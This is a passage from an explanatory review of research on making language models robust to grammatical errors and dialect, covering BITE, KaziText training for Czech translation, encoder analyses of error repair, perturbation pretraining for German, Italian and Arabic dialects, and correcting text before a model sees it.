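BITE also made the model more accurate under attack on unfamiliar genres than training on altered examples did. In a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, BERT trained on Morpheus-style examples scored 83.9% under attack on the genres in its training data, but 75.8% on other genres. Trained with BITE for the same number of epochs, it scored 81.0% on both. The altered examples may have taught the model to ignore word endings mainly in familiar genres, whereas BITE processes every text the same way.

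The evidence on dialect is weaker. Tan and colleagues had no suitable dialect tasks, so they measured how well BERT predicted hidden words in interviews with AAVE speakers and in forum posts in Colloquial Singapore English. They used a version of perplexity, where a lower number means better prediction:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{L}{0.15\,N}\right)$$

$L$ is the total loss on the hidden tokens, 0.15 is the share of tokens hidden, and $N$ is the number of words. With BITE, $N$ also includes the grammar symbols, which make the text 13% to 15% longer. The last column of the table shows the result recalculated with the original number of words.

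| Text | Without BITE | With BITE, as published | With BITE, original word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAVE interviews | 13.9 | 9.8 | 14.0 |
| Singapore English forum | 92.6 | 52.7 | 89.9 |
| Standard English | 7.7 | 7.9 | 10.8 |

(The Singapore figure assumes that the paper's table has two totals in each other's place, because they match the published perplexities only when exchanged.)

The improvement on dialect almost disappears in the last column, and Standard English becomes harder to predict. Tan and colleagues argue that using the original count would unfairly penalise BITE because it always produces longer sequences. But their control experiment suggests that the extra symbols explain most of the published gain. When they replaced every grammar symbol with the same meaningless one, perplexity on AAVE fell even further, to 9.0. With base forms and no symbols, it was 13.3. BITE protects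 a model against Morpheus, but these figures don't show that it helps the model understand dialect.

BITE also depends on software that labels parts of speech, which can fail on the sentences BITE is meant to help with. In "it could turns out even better", the software mislabeled "turns" as a noun already in its base form and left it whole. Because BITE only deals with endings, it also can't supply a missing article or an "is" that an AAVE speaker left out.

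### Sentences from Czech users

Náplava and colleagues tested realistic training errors more directly. They trained a Czech-to-English translation system on a mixture of clean text and text that KaziText had altered using the error profiles of learners, native students, people in web discussions and young Romani speakers of Czech. They tested it on 2,223 sentences from users of the translation site reverso.net. People had corrected each sentence and translated it into English, so the researchers could score each system on both the original and the corrected wording.

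| System | Users' own wording | Hand-corrected wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained on KaziText errors | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Automatic correction, then the ordinary system | 44.1 | 50.4 |

The users' errors lowered the ordinary system's score by 7.6 BLEU points. Training on KaziText's errors recovered 3.7 of those points (49%), and automatic correction recovered 0.8 (11%). Both methods lowered the score on the corrected sentences by about half a point. Extra training can't explain the gain, because the researchers kept the number of training steps the same.

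This is better evidence than another test on synthetic errors, because the users' own errors were in their original places and at their natural rate. It is less direct evidence about learners, because many of the users were probably native Czech speakers who wanted an English translation. The study also didn't train a comparison system on less realistic errors, such as random letters, so the result shows that KaziText's errors are realistic enough to be useful in training, but not how much of the gain depends on their realism.

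The amount of error in the training data also matters. When Náplava and colleagues trained a grammatical analyser on text with different error rates, it did best on a group's synthetic test text when the training rate was close to that group's real error rate. Across their tasks, systems adapted to errors began to outperform ordinary ones by the time 5% of words needed editing. English learners' essays mostly exceed that rate, but fluent writers' texts may fall below it, so training on errors could make a system slightly worse on those texts.

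### How training changes the model

*A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2025) examines the vectors inside translation models and suggests how the models learn to cope with grammatical errors. The researchers put one wrong article, preposition or noun number into each sentence where they could. They tested four models before and after fine-tuning (further training) on sentences with the same type of error, and also fine-tuned copies of the models on the clean sentences.

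In English-to-Spanish translation, the errors lowered the original models' scores by 0.7 to 1.4 points on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. After fine-tuning on clean text, the loss was still 0.6 to 1.1 points. After fine-tuning on text with errors, it was at most 0.06 points for articles, 0.17 for noun number and 0.29 for prepositions.

The researchers then examined the encoder, the part of the model that processes the source sentence. They trained a simple classifier on the vectors from each layer to tell whether a word was wrong. The classifier's performance generally improved through the first half of the layers. In the models fine-tuned on errors, it got worse in later layers, while the wrong word's vector became almost identical to the one the correct word would have had. The encoder therefore seems to detect the error first and then repair it.

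To find which parts of the model make the repair, Issam and colleagues switched off one attention head at a time (heads are the units that carry out attention within a layer). They looked for heads whose removal left the wrong word's vector furthest from the correct word's vector. For a wrong English article, these heads drew mostly on adjectives and nouns, which help determine whether "a" or "an" is right. For a wrong preposition, they drew mainly on verbs, nouns and determiners. Fine-tuning on errors made the later layers rely more on these heads.

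Using neighbouring words to repair an error should be harder when those words are wrong too. Learners' errors cluster, so a test with one error per sentence probably understates the difficulty. The researchers found a similar pattern with Morpheus, which can make several changes per sentence, but those errors were synthetic and all of one kind. Their study explains how a model can learn to repair the errors in its training data, but it doesn't show whether the model will repair the errors learners make.

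### Random letters and real dialects

Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, tested whether synthetic changes prepare a model for real dialects. In August 2026 they reported results for Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, after further pretraining on German, Italian and Arabic web text. One version trained on unchanged text, and the others on text altered in one of four ways:

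- **Random letters:** the program adds, deletes, replaces or swaps letters.
- **Sound changes:** it respells words according to known sound differences between standard languages and dialects.
- **Random tokens:** it replaces up to 5% of the tokens with arbitrary ones.
- **Different splits:** it leaves the spelling alone but makes the tokenizer divide words in unusual ways.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the model's vectors for standard-language text and tested them on dialect text. The tasks included recognising what a user wants, finding names, and identifying a text's topic or sentiment. The table shows the gain in points over the original model, averaged from the published results for three tasks per language.

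| Further training | German dialects | Italian dialects | Arabic dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Random letters | 5.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Sound changes | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Random tokens | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Different splits | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Training on text with random letter changes gave the largest average gain, 4.3 points, but training on unchanged text gave 2.8. Without that control, researchers would have credited the letter changes with the whole improvement. Compared with training on unchanged text, the random changes added 3.8 points for German, 0.7 for Italian and nothing for Arabic.

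These differences are consistent with how the dialects vary. In the test data, the German dialects differ from the standard mainly in spelling, while the Italian ones also have regional vocabulary. The Arabic dialects differ in vocabulary and word forms as well as spelling. Training on letter changes can teach a model to tolerate a respelled word, but not to understand a different word. Llama 2's tokenizer may also matter. It already splits Arabic into pieces of about one letter each, so an unfamiliar spelling can hardly split words further.

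The types of training also seem to work differently. Srivastava and Chiang measured how similar the model's vectors were for a standard sentence and its dialect equivalent. After training with random letters, gains on dialect tasks were larger where this similarity had risen more (a correlation of 0.81), but were unrelated to how well the model predicted text. After training on unchanged text, the gains were instead correlated with better text prediction, though more weakly (0.38). Differences between languages may explain part of the 0.81 correlation, because German had both large gains and a large rise in similarity.

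The sound changes imitate dialects more closely than random letters do, but they helped less in all three languages, perhaps because random letters expose the model to a wider range of spellings. A gain from training is therefore uncertain evidence that synthetic errors resemble real variation, since unrealistic errors can also teach a model something useful. The lack of a gain on Arabic is more informative because it suggests which kinds of variation the letter changes leave out. Similarly, training on random letters may do little for AAVE grammar, since leaving out "is" doesn't change the spelling of any word.

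### Correcting the text first

A developer can also correct the user's text before the model receives it, instead of training the model on errors. Belinkov and Bisk tried this with Google Translate, accepting the first suggestion from Google's spellchecker for every word it marked. Correction raised the French score from 16.7 to 21.4 and the German score from 18.6 to 25.0, which recovered 18% and 32% of the loss. The Czech score fell from 12.3 to 11.2. The spellchecker often listed many possible endings for a Czech word, and the first one could easily be wrong.

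The tools in these studies are old, and today's language models are probably much better at correcting text. But the best method also depends on the task. In tests with synthetic errors, Náplava and colleagues found that automatic correction worked better than training on errors for grammatical analysis and name recognition, where they had little training data, but worse for translation, where they had plenty.

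Another objection, from Tan and colleagues, is that a separate correction model needs its own training data and would double the computing needed for each request. They worry that organisations with small budgets would rather accept worse service for minority users than pay for the second model.

With dialect, correction can also remove information. Suppose an AAVE speaker writes, "The printer be jamming when I print labels." Changing the habitual "be" to "is" could make a recurring problem sound like a single jam, and a chatbot might explain how to remove the paper instead of looking for the cause. Giving the model both versions would be safer than giving it only the corrected one, because it could still check what the user wrote. Correction can also spoil tasks that depend on the original wording, such as editing dialogue that a writer has deliberately put in dialect.

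A tester can measure the effect of correction by adding an automatically corrected version to the three versions of each prompt described earlier. If $A$ is the model's accuracy on that version, $R$ its accuracy on the user's own wording and $H$ its accuracy on the human rendering, correction recovers $(A - R)/(H - R)$ of the loss. This ratio is unreliable when $H - R$ is only a point or two, so the tester should also report the three accuracies. For dialect, some prompts should depend on features that a corrector might remove, such as habitual "be". Otherwise the model can still answer correctly after the correction has changed the user's meaning, and the test won't detect the change.
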